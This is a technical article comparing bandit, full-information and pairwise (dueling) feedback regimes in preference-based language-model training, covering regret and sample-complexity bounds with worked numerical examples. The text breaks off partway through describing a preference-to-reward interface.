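# Learning from partial feedback in preference-based training: bandit and full-information regimes compared

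## What do human raters and the training algorithm get to see?

Preference-based training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's judgements of a language model's output to shape its behaviour. Developers use it where nobody can write a rule for good output but most people recognise it when they read it, as with the clarity of a summary or the tone of a reply. People compare a few outputs and pick the ones they prefer, and a second network learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the second network scores highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method from experiments in 2017, in which people chose between clips of Atari games, to its first uses on language models in 2019 and its fame after the release of ChatGPT.

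People judge only a tiny fraction of the responses a model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^470 possible 100-token responses to any one prompt, and a rater compares two of them, or perhaps nine. Nobody finds out how people would have judged the rest. Theorists of online learning, the study of decisions made over repeated rounds, call this partial feedback and have worked out how much it hinders learning under precise assumptions. Applying their results to language models requires knowing who receives which feedback, and that changes from one stage of training to the next.

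### The training pipeline

Many later training recipes derive from OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next token of existing text. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible complete response y. Theorists call a rule that assigns such probabilities a policy.

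The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. The loss is the same as in pretraining, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each token of the response. After this step, the model answers a question where GPT-3 might have continued with more questions. The fine-tuned model also serves as the reference model, π_ref, in later steps.

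Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses for each of about 33,000 prompts. Most of the responses were sampled from the supervised models. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36.

The team then fitted a reward model to the comparisons, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single score r(x, y). The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B:

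P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Let y⁺ be the response that the rater preferred and y⁻ the one that lost. Training minimises the average over all comparisons of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

which is the same as choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most likely (maximum likelihood). If raters prefer one response to another in 60 of 100 comparisons, the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. A wider gap would pay too much for the 40 dissenting votes. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and Ouyang and colleagues simply shifted the scores until the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

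Reinforcement learning is the last step. The model samples responses to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, without any human labels), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The objective, apart from an optional term that rehearses pretraining text, is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

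where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses sampled from π. The KL divergence is the average, over those same responses, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model moves away, and the weight β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is a stand-in. As Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, a finite set of comparisons cannot cover all prompts and responses, so the learned scores match the true ones only for responses of the kind that raters saw.

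This recipe is now one part of a longer process. Lambert describes how developers added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs code. Lambert adds that training for several 2026 models ends with merging specialist models into one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons.

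### What one round of feedback reveals

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D, with true rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. A learner who doesn't know these rewards must choose one response each round. The table shows what one round reveals under each feedback regime considered here.

| Regime | The learner chooses | The learner receives | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
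| Full information | C | A = 1.0, B = 0.6, C = 0.2, D = 0 | nothing |
| Bandit | C | C = 0.2 | the values of A, B and D |
| Pairwise (dueling) | B and C | "B is better" (probability 0.60) or "C is better" (0.40) | all four values, and A and D altogether |

The probabilities in the last row come from the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives σ(0.6 − 0.2) = 0.60. On this scale, the worst response is still preferred to the best in 27% of comparisons, so a single comparison provides little information. The other two rows leave out noise, although in most of the theory the learner receives a random reward whose average is the true value.

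*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) illustrates these kinds of feedback with everyday examples. An investor who buys one stock each morning can see that evening how every other stock did, which is full information. A news site that shows one headline learns whether the visitor clicked on it and nothing about the others, which is bandit feedback (named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose payouts are unknown). A shop that offers a customer one price falls between the two, because if the customer buys, the shop can infer that they would also have bought at any lower price. A reward model is meant to make a similar inference when it scores a response that no rater has seen, but it has to learn the connection between responses from data, whereas the shop can assume the connection between prices.

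Slivkins uses the term "partial feedback" only for cases between bandit feedback and full information. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) treats bandit learning itself as learning from partial feedback. The wider usage is more convenient here, so "partial feedback" will mean any feedback short of full information.

Theorists measure the price of missing information in two ways. Regret is the total value lost over T rounds, compared with always using the single option that turns out best:

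regret = max over options i of Σₜ [value of i in round t − value of the option chosen in round t]

A learner who picks among the four responses at random earns 0.45 a round on average, which is 0.55 less than A earns, so its expected regret after 100 rounds is 55. If the learner picks at random for only 20 rounds and then always chooses A, its expected regret stops growing at 11. When each round brings a new context, such as a new visitor or a new prompt, regret is measured against the best policy, since no single option suits every context. A method that works under full information can fail when some values are missing. In *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018), the rule "choose whatever has the best average so far" has bounded regret under full information, but under bandit feedback its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

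Sample complexity is the number of judgements or rewards a learner needs to find a policy whose value is within ε of the best. It does not include the reward lost during learning.

For preference-based training, the second measure is usually the better fit because developers care about the model they have when training stops. A poor response that teaches the reward model something may be more useful than a good one that raters have already compared many times. Showing a poor response to a paid labeler wastes only a minute of their time, whereas in a medical trial, one of the original motives for studying bandits, each round treats a patient and a bad choice does immediate harm. Regret is the natural measure when the raters are real users who need the answer.

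### Which regime each stage belongs to

Supervised fine-tuning is a full-information problem when treated as token prediction. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the demonstration shows which token came next. Knowing that token is enough to compute the loss of the model's prediction and of every other prediction it could have made.

When training is treated as a problem of choosing among responses, a demonstration gives only partial feedback. Suppose a labeler writes response A as the demonstration. Training raises the probability of A, so the combined probability of B, C and D must fall. How that fall is divided depends on the network, not on the merits of the three responses, because nothing in the demonstration distinguishes B, which is worth 0.6, from D, which is worth 0. The demonstration also comes without a score. Lambert similarly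 contrasts instruction tuning, which works token by token towards one specific response, with RLHF, which compares whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

Label collection uses pairwise feedback, and its queries are expensive. Lambert mentions data budgets of around $100,000 to $1 million, more than many open research groups could afford. Ranking several responses at a time, as the InstructGPT labelers did, yields more comparisons from each reading. In the example, ranking all four responses would give six comparisons and, if the labeler made no mistake, the correct order. It would not show how far apart the rewards are, since rewards of 1.0, 0.99, 0.98 and 0 would produce the same order. And with 10^470 candidates instead of four, the ranking would cover only the few responses the labeler sees.

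Developers can ask raters to score single responses instead of comparing several. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rate the overall quality of single responses from 1 to 7, which is bandit feedback with some noise, but they used those ratings to evaluate finished models and trained the reward model on rankings.

Fitting the reward model turns the existing comparisons into a function that can score any output, without adding new feedback. The function will score A even if raters compared only B, C and D, but that score is an extrapolation.

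In the reinforcement-learning stage, the algorithm submits a response and gets back one score from the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up "a bandit environment". It presents a prompt, takes a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. Each score takes one pass through a network (of 6 billion parameters in their case) and no human time. When raters compare two responses, the value of a third remains unknown, whereas the developer can run the reward model on any response. If a prompt had only four possible responses, the algorithm could score all of them in every round and have full information about the learned reward. Real prompts have far too many possible responses to compute every score, so the algorithm samples a few and works with their scores. Even scoring every response would not provide full information about what people want.

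The KL penalty in the objective needs no outside feedback. It depends only on the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to a response, and the algorithm can calculate those for any response.

An automatic checker changes what the score means but not the feedback regime. The algorithm still gets a value for each sampled answer and none for the answers it did not sample. That value is now the true reward, or at least the true result of the check, since a mathematics answer that is right by luck also passes. Sampling takes more compute than checking, and Lambert's figures for reinforcement learning indicate the scale. The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek R1, the model that made the method popular in 2025, took about 147,000 GPU hours, roughly 5% of the total. By 2026, single test runs in research on scaling such training took between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU hours.

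### The model behind the theory

Most of the theorems need a cleaner object than this pipeline. Xiong and colleagues supply one that stays close to practice, a contextual bandit with a KL penalty. The prompt is the context, and it comes from a fixed distribution. A complete response is the action. In each round the learner submits two responses to the same prompt and receives one preference, which follows the Bradley–Terry model for some true reward r* between 0 and 1. The learner wants a policy π with a high value of

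J(π) = E[r*(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

(Xiong and colleagues write η for β, while some other papers use η for 1/β.) This is the objective of the reinforcement-learning stage with the true reward in place of the learned one. For any reward function r the best policy has an explicit form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If the reference model produces each of the four responses a quarter of the time, then with β = 0.1 the best policy gives A 98% of the probability and B nearly all the rest. With β = 1, the shares are 40%, 27%, 18% and 15%. The penalty therefore changes which policy is best. In an ordinary bandit problem, the best policy always chooses A. Here, with β = 1, that policy would have a value of −0.39, below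 the reference model's 0.45 and the best attainable value of 0.52. The unknown constant in the Bradley–Terry scores does not affect these probabilities, because adding the same amount to all four rewards multiplies every factor by the same number.

Xiong and colleagues then ask how many comparisons a learner needs to find a policy whose J lies within ε of the best (the sample complexity). They study learners limited to a fixed set of old comparisons (the offline setting), learners that choose new pairs as they go (online), and mixtures of the two. The online setting has a counterpart in industry. According to Xiong and colleagues, the teams behind Anthropic's early assistant and Meta's Llama 2 typically gave raters updated models about once a week and added the new comparisons to the data.

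A language model produces a response one token at a time, but a formulation with a single action per prompt cannot show which tokens led to the reward. It also covers only one response. Lambert notes that conversations of several turns call for a longer horizon, and a single choice is an even poorer description of a coding agent that works through dozens of steps.

The model also has one reward function for everybody. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another in 72.6% of cases, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the disagreements came from different values or from inconsistent choices, because Bradley–Terry raters with identical values also disagree. A more informative test comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who trained reward models on four groups of labelers and predicted the choices of a fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for labelers whose choices were in the training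 data. A common reward function therefore seems a fair approximation within that workforce. But OpenAI had selected these people with a screening test and given them all the same instructions, and the general public may be less uniform. Misjudgments by raters who cannot see everything a model did, such as the commands an agent ran before it wrote its report, are a different problem, because partial feedback concerns the responses that no rater judges.

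Xiong and colleagues also assume in their proofs that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, though they expect the analysis to extend to richer classes of reward function. Under this assumption, the learner has to find only d weights, however many responses there are. Reward models used in practice learn their features along with the weights, so nobody can directly determine d for an actual system.

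The most consequential omission is in the reinforcement learning step. Xiong and colleagues assume an oracle that returns the exact best policy for any reward function, so sample complexity in their theorems counts only human comparisons. A real training run has to approximate the best policy from sampled responses and their scores, and the theorems don't count the samples this takes under bandit feedback.

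## How much does bandit feedback cost in classical online learning?

In the example with four responses, the learner sees four rewards per round with full information and only one with bandit feedback. If nothing connects the options, bandit feedback requires about four times as many rounds, or about K times as many with K options. The factor is smaller when one choice also reveals something about other options, and it can almost disappear in classification problems where each question has a single right answer.

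The classical results assume nothing about how the rewards are generated. In each round, an adversary assigns every option a reward between 0 and 1. The adversary may know the learner's algorithm but not its next random draw. Losses, defined as 1 − reward, are easier to work with here. Responses A, B, C and D have losses of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.

The learner has to choose at random, because an adversary can predict any deterministic rule. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) demonstrates this with a simple example. Whenever the rule picks option 1, the adversary gives option 2 a loss of 0 and all others a loss of 1. Otherwise, only option 1 has a loss of 0. The learner loses 1 in every round, while either option 1 or option 2 loses 1 in at most half of them, so the regret after T rounds is at least T/2.

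### Hedge: every loss is visible

Hedge, also known as exponential weights, is the standard algorithm for full information. It keeps a running total Lᵢ of each option's losses and chooses option i with probability

pᵢ = exp(−η · Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−η · Lⱼ)

where the learning rate η sets how quickly the learner abandons options that do badly. With η = 1, one round in the example raises A's probability from 25% to 40%, and ten identical rounds raise it to 98%. The best policies under the KL penalty gave A the same shares, because the two formulas coincide when the reference model favours no response and β = 1/(ηt) after t identical rounds.

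Hedge's regret bound comes from tracking W, the sum of exp(−η · Lᵢ) over all options. Before the first round every total is zero, so W = K. Each round multiplies W by Σᵢ pᵢ · exp(−η · ℓᵢ), where ℓᵢ is option i's loss in that round. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) limits this factor to exp(−η · m + η²/8), where m is the learner's expected loss. After T rounds, W is therefore at most K · exp(−η · M + η²T/8), where M is the learner's total expected loss. But W also includes the term for the best option, exp(−η · L*), and cannot be smaller than that. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

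M − L* ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8

The left-hand side is the expected regret. A small η makes the learner slow to leave its even starting position among K options, and a large η makes it overreact to single rounds. The best compromise, η = √(8 ln K / T), gives

regret ≤ √((T/2) · ln K)

For K = 1,000 and T = 100,000, this is about 590, or 0.006 per round. A million options would raise it only to about 830, because it depends on K only through log K.

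### EXP3: only the chosen loss is visible

Under bandit feedback the learner cannot keep Hedge's running totals. EXP3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation", replaces the missing losses with estimates and, as the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) describes it, applies Hedge to those. The estimate for option i is

ℓ̂ᵢ = ℓᵢ / pᵢ if the learner chose i, and 0 otherwise

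Dividing by the probability makes the estimate correct on average. If the learner picks among the four responses at random, it chooses C one time in four and records 0.8/0.25 = 3.2. The other three times it records 0 for C, so the average is C's true loss, 0.8. The zeros also keep the learner exploring, because each option it did not choose gains probability relative to the one it chose.

Any single estimate can be far off, however. If an option has a loss of 0.8 and a probability of 1 in 1,000, its estimate is 0 in 999 rounds out of 1,000 and 800 in the remaining one. This variance is the source of the factor K, and the argument used for Hedge shows how. Hoeffding's lemma no longer applies because estimates can exceed 1, but the inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 holds for every x ≥ 0 and leads to

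regret ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) · Σₜ E[Σᵢ pᵢ · ℓ̂ᵢ²]

With true losses in place of estimates, the inner sum would be an average of squared losses and could not exceed 1. Under bandit feedback only the chosen option has a non-zero estimate, and it contributes pᵢ · (ℓᵢ/pᵢ)² = ℓᵢ²/pᵢ. Since the learner chooses option i with probability pᵢ, the expected value is

Σᵢ pᵢ · (ℓᵢ²/pᵢ) = Σᵢ ℓᵢ² ≤ K

The probabilities cancel because an option that the learner rarely chooses contributes proportionally more when it is chosen. Each option therefore adds its full squared loss on average. In the example with random choice, the sum is 0 + 0.16 + 0.64 + 1 = 1.8 under bandit feedback and a quarter of that, 0.45, under full information.

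With K in place of 1, the bound becomes (ln K)/η + ηKT/2. The best learning rate is √(2 ln K / (KT)), which gives

regret ≤ √(2TK · ln K)

For the same K and T, this bound is about 37,000, compared with 590 for Hedge. The learner has to take much smaller steps, with η at 0.0004 instead of 0.024. A factor of 2 between the two bounds comes from the cruder inequality, and the rest is √1,000, or about 32. *Online Learning* (2019), a textbook, also finds that bandit feedback increases this algorithm's regret bound by a factor of √K. Because regret grows with √T, a factor of √K in regret becomes a factor of K in rounds. To guarantee an average loss within 0.05 of the best option's, Hedge needs about 1,400 rounds and EXP3 about 5.5 million.

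These are averages over the learner's random draws, and the large estimates make individual runs less predictable. The survey describes a modified version of EXP3 whose regret stays below 5.15 · √(TK · ln(K/δ)) with probability 1 − δ. For K = 1,000, T = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 175,000. Regret cannot exceed 100,000 in that many rounds, so the bound provides no useful guarantee at this size.

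### Why √(KT) is the limit

A cleverer algorithm could not avoid most of this disadvantage. Suppose each of the 1,000 options is a coin that gives a reward of 1 for heads. One coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the other 999 are fair. In 100,000 rounds, a bandit learner can toss each coin 100 times on average. A fair coin shows 60 or more heads in 100 tosses about 2.8% of the time, so about 28 fair coins would be expected to match or beat the better coin's average of 60. A learner with full information sees all 1,000 results in every round. After 1,000 rounds, the better coin's expected lead is more than six times the typical random variation in a fair coin's count.

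In general, the learner needs about 1/Δ² tosses to detect a lead of Δ, and T rounds provide T/K tosses per coin. A lead of Δ = √(K/T) is therefore too small to detect reliably. Every round spent on a fair coin adds Δ to the regret, which comes to around T · √(K/T) = √(KT), or 10,000 in this case.

The survey proves a theorem based on this sketch. For every bandit algorithm, there are coins on which its regret is at least √(KT)/20, even though the rewards come from fixed probabilities rather than an adversary. With the numbers used here, this lower bound is only 500, which is below Hedge's guarantee of 590 and so does not separate the two regimes. The lemma behind the theorem gives a stronger lower bound of about 2,500 with a lead of 0.05, more than four times Hedge's guarantee under full information. An algorithm called INF ("implicitly normalized forecaster") removes the logarithm from EXP3's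 upper bound and achieves regret of order √(KT), which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

Regret can grow more slowly on easier problems. If rewards come from fixed distributions and the best option leads by a margin Δ that does not shrink as T grows, regret can grow as slowly as a power of log T. The survey's bound for an algorithm that handles both this case and adversarially chosen rewards still has a factor of K/Δ.

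### Between one loss and all of them

Choosing one option often reveals something about similar ones. For example, someone who clicks on one advertisement would probably have clicked on others like it. Theorists describe such cases with a feedback graph, in which a line between two options means that choosing either reveals the losses of both. The only change EXP3 needs is to divide each observed loss by the probability of seeing it, which is the probability of choosing that option or any of its neighbours.

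According to the survey, regret is then of order √(αT), up to logarithms, where α is the size of the largest set of options with no lines between them. α is 1 if every option reveals every other, which is full information, and K if there are no lines. If 1,000 options fall into 20 groups of 50 and each choice reveals its whole group, α is 20, and over T = 100,000 rounds √(αT) is about 1,400 instead of 10,000. Two paraphrases of a language model's answer probably deserve similar rewards, but nobody can draw the graph in advance, and changing a single digit can make a right answer wrong.

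Feedback can also be limited to certain rounds, so that the learner may see all the losses, but only in m rounds of its choice. The survey gives a regret of order T · √((ln K)/m) for this setting. Ignoring constants, about 690 fully revealed rounds give the same regret bound as bandit feedback in all 100,000 rounds.

In some problems the learner does not even see the loss of the option it chose. A shop that sets a price, for example, never learns how much more a customer would have paid. Partial monitoring is the general theory of such problems. After each choice the learner receives a signal, and the rules of the game determine how signals relate to losses. Games with finitely many options and outcomes fall into four classes according to how fast the best achievable regret grows, ignoring logarithmic factors.

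| Growth of regret | Value at T = 100,000 | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | One option is never worse than any other, so the learner needs no feedback |
| √T | about 320 | The options worth choosing also provide the information needed to compare them, as in bandit problems |
| T^(2/3) | about 2,200 | The learner can get the information only by choosing an option that costs something |
| T | 100,000 | No signal distinguishes the better option from the worse one |

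Spam filtering belongs to the T^(2/3) class when the filter can learn whether a message was spam only by paying someone to read it. If it pays for m readings at a cost of 1 each, its remaining errors add a loss of about 1/√m per round, or T/√m over T rounds. The total, m + T/√m, is lowest when m is around T^(2/3), and the total is then also of order T^(2/3).

The last class matters for human feedback. If raters cannot tell a real citation from an invented one, citation accuracy falls in this class, and collecting more judgements does not help. Pairwise comparisons are also signals, since the rater never reports a value, but they usually distinguish better responses from worse ones.

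### When the learner is told only "right" or "wrong"

Training against an automatic checker resembles multiclass classification more than it does a standard multi-armed bandit problem. The learner receives an example, such as an image or a mathematics question, and predicts one of K labels. Under full information it then sees the correct label, while under bandit feedback it learns only whether its prediction was correct. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, give the example of ImageNet, an image collection with more than 10,000 labels, where a person looks at an image and its predicted label and accepts or rejects the label.

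A learner told that its guess is right knows the label and so has full information for that round, while a learner told that its guess is wrong can eliminate only one of the K labels. With two labels, the bandit and full-information regimes are identical, because eliminating one label identifies the other.

Theorists compare the learner with the best member of a hypothesis class H, a set of functions that assign a label to every example. H might contain every function a network can compute with different weights. In the realizable case, some hypothesis in H labels every example correctly, while in the agnostic case even the best one can make mistakes.

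The realizable case is the simplest. Suppose the learner predicts the most common label among the remaining hypotheses and discards every hypothesis that the feedback contradicts. Under full information, each mistake eliminates at least half of the hypotheses, because at least as many predicted the learner's wrong label as predicted the correct one. A class of a million hypotheses therefore allows at most 19 mistakes. Under bandit feedback, a mistake eliminates only the hypotheses that made the same wrong prediction, which may be as few as 1 in K when there are K labels. The limit rises to K · ln|H|, or about 13,800 mistakes for the same class with K = 1,000.

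Daniely and Halbertal proved in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (2018, first appeared in 2013) that a similar limit holds for every hypothesis class, including infinite ones. They replace log|H| with the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner with full information. In the realizable case, bandit feedback multiplies the number of mistakes by at most 8K · log K. In the agnostic case, it multiplies regret by about √K, up to logarithmic factors.

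In the realizable case, a factor close to K can be unavoidable. Suppose an exam keeps repeating ten unrelated questions, each with 1,000 possible answers. A learner who sees the right answer after each attempt makes at most ten mistakes, but one who is told only whether the attempt was right may have to try half the answers to each question, making about 5,000 mistakes in all. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) later removed the logarithm for randomized learners, leaving a factor of order K. Deterministic learners can still face a factor of K · log K.

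The factor multiplies the limit on mistakes under full information, which can be small even when the learner has many features. For linear classifiers that separate the labels by a margin of 1/D, Daniely and Halbertal cite a limit of 2D² mistakes under full information and prove a limit of 8K · log K · D² under bandit feedback. Neither limit depends on the number of features.

### The size of the hypothesis class

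As Erez and colleagues point out, the examples that prove the √K factor unavoidable in the agnostic setting allow many labels to be right at once. Most classification problems have one right label, or at most a few, and EXP3's analysis gives a reason to expect a smaller factor there. The K in that analysis comes from adding up squared losses over the labels. With one right label, the other K − 1 labels each have a loss of 1. Subtracting 1 from every loss leaves comparisons between labels unchanged, but it gives the right label a loss of −1 and the others a loss of 0, so the squares add up to 1 instead of K − 1.

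But this subtraction makes the algorithm unstable. The inequality behind EXP3 fails for negative losses, and if the learner is right with a label that had a probability of 1 in 1,000, the estimated loss is −1,000. The weight of every hypothesis that favoured this label then jumps. Erez and colleagues add a term to the algorithm that prevents any hypothesis from more than doubling its probability in one round. The term has a cost of its own, which grows with the number of hypotheses. Apart from logarithms, the best achievable regret is

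min{ |H| + √T, √(KT · log|H|) }

For K = 1,000 and T = 100,000, a class of 500 hypotheses has a regret of around 800. This does not depend on K, because the learner can test so few hypotheses one by one instead of testing labels. With a million hypotheses, the right-hand expression is smaller, at about 37,000. The switch happens when |H| is around √(KT), which is 10,000 here. Language models are far above this threshold, since a network with 6 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 96 billion possible settings.

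Erez and colleagues use a problem with a hidden question-answer pair to show why large classes suffer the full increase in regret from bandit feedback. Suppose there are ten equally common questions and one default answer that is right a third of the time on all of them. On one question, one of 1,000 other answers is right two thirds of the time. A learner who always gives the default answer loses a third of a point each time this question comes up, or about 3,300 points over 100,000 rounds. A learner who looks for the better answer must try up to 10,000 combinations of question and answer and loses a third of a point on nearly every attempt, also about 3,300 points in total. With more questions, the hidden answer would matter less but take longer to find. With ten questions, which is √(T/K), both strategies lose about the same amount, and the regret is of order √(KT).

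### Regret and sample complexity diverge

The hidden answer matters much less when the learner only needs a good classifier at the end and wrong guesses during training don't count. With C questions, finding the answer improves accuracy by 1/(3C). If that is less than ε, the learner can ignore it. Otherwise C is at most 1/(3ε), and the search covers at most about K/(3ε) question-answer combinations. Converting a regret bound into a sample complexity gives a much larger number, because regret of √(KT) means an average regret of √(K/T) per round, which falls to ε only when T reaches K/ε².

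Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification*, proved that this difference holds in general. Their algorithm finds a hypothesis within ε of the best, with probability 1 − δ, after a number of predictions of order

(K⁹ + 1/ε²) · log(|H|/δ)

As ε approaches zero, 1/ε² dominates. This is also the rate under full information, so bandit feedback is then worse by only a constant factor that does not depend on K. For K = 1,000, however, K⁹ is 10^27, so this advantage would appear only at an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Erez and Koren (2025), in *From Contextual Combinatorial Semi-Bandits to Bandit List Classification*, reduced the K⁹ term to K⁷, which is still 10^21.

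*The Sample Complexity of Multiclass and Sparse Contextual Bandits* (Erez, Chen and colleagues, 2026) closed the gap with a bound of order (1/ε² + K/ε) · log(|H|/δ) and proved that it is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The table compares the rates for K = 1,000, omitting constants and the factor log(|H|/δ).

| ε | Right label shown: 1/ε² | Only "right" or "wrong": 1/ε² + K/ε | General bandit rate: K/ε² | Price of "right" or "wrong" |
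|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,100 | 100,000 | 101 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 110,000 | 10 million | 11 |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 2 million | 1 billion | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 100 million | 110 million | 100 billion | 1.1 |

Learning from bandit feedback takes about as many examples as learning from full information only when ε is well below 1/K. At an accuracy of one percentage point, which many developers would consider good, the learner still needs eleven times as many examples with bandit feedback.

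Better exploration lets the algorithms use fewer rounds. A learner who guesses uniformly among K labels is right in one round out of K on average and has to count that round K times, so its estimate of a hypothesis's accuracy has variance of order K. The algorithms in all three papers first look for a mixture of hypotheses that guesses better. In the 2026 version, Hedge finds this mixture. For about K/ε rounds, the learner guesses at random, and Hedge raises the weight of hypotheses that were right in rounds where the current mixture would rarely have been right. The learner then takes half of its predictions from the mixture and half at random. This makes the variance small enough that the learner can estimate the accuracy of every hypothesis in H at once from about 1/ε² + K/ε further rounds.

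Rare questions make the K/ε term unavoidable. Suppose a question makes up a fraction ε of all examples and has one right answer among K. The learner needs about K/2 attempts to find that answer and gets one attempt every 1/ε rounds. With K = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the search takes about 50,000 rounds.

This search is also why bandit feedback multiplies the number of rounds by more in the realizable case, even though that case sounds easier. *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2014) gives sample complexities under full information that grow with 1/ε when some hypothesis is always right and with 1/ε² when none is. In the agnostic case, the learner has to average out noise even if it sees every label, and for small ε this takes more rounds than the search. In the realizable case, there is little noise to average out. The search takes K/ε rounds where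 full information would take 1/ε, so the learner needs K times as many rounds however small ε becomes.

Checking final answers to a mathematics problem fits this theory quite well, because one answer is right and a wrong attempt uses only computing time. The theory fits less well if the options are complete responses, since many derivations end in the same answer. Erez and colleagues cover this case with a parameter s, the largest total reward that the options for one example can have, and the 1/ε² term becomes s/ε². If a fixed share of all responses were right, s would grow in proportion to K and the rate would return to K/ε².

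### When the options are all possible texts

When a prompt has 10^470 possible responses, bounds that grow with a power of K are uninformative. A regret bound of √(KT) is less than T, the most any learner can lose, only if T exceeds K. EXP3 would therefore need more than 10^470 rounds before its guarantee was better than the result of choosing the worst response every time. The K/ε term in the classification results has the same problem.

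Hedge's bound would still be useful with full information, because the natural logarithm of 10^470 is only about 1,080. The regret after 100,000 rounds would be at most about 7,400, or 0.07 per round. But nobody can supply the rewards of all those responses in every round.

The lower bounds are harder to dismiss than the upper bounds because they apply to every algorithm. If one response in 10^470 had a reward of 1, all others had 0, and there were no clues to which one it was, no feasible amount of sampling would find it. Preference-based training does improve language models with tens of thousands of comparisons, so the rewards of different responses cannot be as unrelated as these theorems allow. A useful guarantee has to assume some connection between them. For instance, if the reward depends on d features of the response, the bound can depend on d instead of K.

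## How much less does a comparison teach than a score?

When two responses are about equally good, the learner learns almost as much from a rater who only picks the better one as from a rater who reports how large the difference seems. When one response is far better, the choice is predictable, so the learner learns very little from it. Regret can still grow with the number of rounds at the same rate as under bandit feedback if the raters' choices reflect a single underlying reward, but it can grow faster if no such reward exists.

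Theorists study learning from comparisons as the dueling bandit problem. In each round the learner picks two options and sees only which one wins. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and colleagues, 2012), an early and influential version, assumes that all options have a consistent true ranking. The setting suits search engines, which can mix the results of two ranking methods on one page and observe which method's links people click.

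### Turning duels into bandit rounds

*Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) showed that a learner can handle duels with an ordinary bandit algorithm. In this setting, each option has a reward between 0 and 1. The learner picks two options and earns their average reward, but sees only which one wins. Picking the best option twice therefore causes no regret, but the duel is a coin toss and provides no information.

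Their main results use a linear link instead of the logistic function, so x beats y with probability (1 + r(x) − r(y))/2. Suppose C, with a reward of 0.2, takes part in every duel. Then A beats C 90% of the time, B 70%, C itself 50%, and D 40%. The gaps between these win rates are exactly half the gaps between the rewards. A bandit algorithm that picks C's opponent and counts each win by that opponent as a reward of 1 is therefore solving the original problem with the reward gaps halved.

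But if C stays in every duel, its low reward causes regret in every round. The Doubler algorithm solves this by dividing time into periods that double in length (2, 4, 8 rounds and so on). In each round, a bandit algorithm chooses one option, and the opponent comes from a list that is fixed for the period. The options the bandit algorithm chose then become the list of opponents for the next period, so both sides improve.

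Ailon and colleagues proved that if the bandit algorithm's regret grows like a power of T, such as √T, Doubler's regret has the same order. If the bandit algorithm's regret is c · log T, Doubler's is at most c · log² T. A second algorithm, for finitely many options, avoids the extra factor of log T. A third lets two bandit algorithms duel each other. It did best in their experiments, but they could only conjecture a bound for it. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) later reduced dueling to two bandit problems to extend results to duels without an underlying reward, provided that one option beats every other more than half the time (a Condorcet winner).

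A more obvious reduction fails. It treats each of the 16 ordered pairs of the four responses as one option, with a reward of 1 when the first response wins. The best option is then "A against D", which the bandit algorithm would learn to pick in nearly every round. Half of the responses it chose would be D, the worst one, for a regret of 0.5 a round. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) proves that this reduction always leads to regret proportional to T, unless all policies are equally good.

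### The preference-to-reward interface

Reinforcement-learning algorithms expect a numerical reward for every response. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, designed an interface that supplies one and asks people only when it has to. It works as follows:

1. The interface starts with a class of candidate reward functions and one baseline response, which it samples at random.
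2. The learner submits a response and requests its reward. If the interface has scored this response before, it returns the same score.
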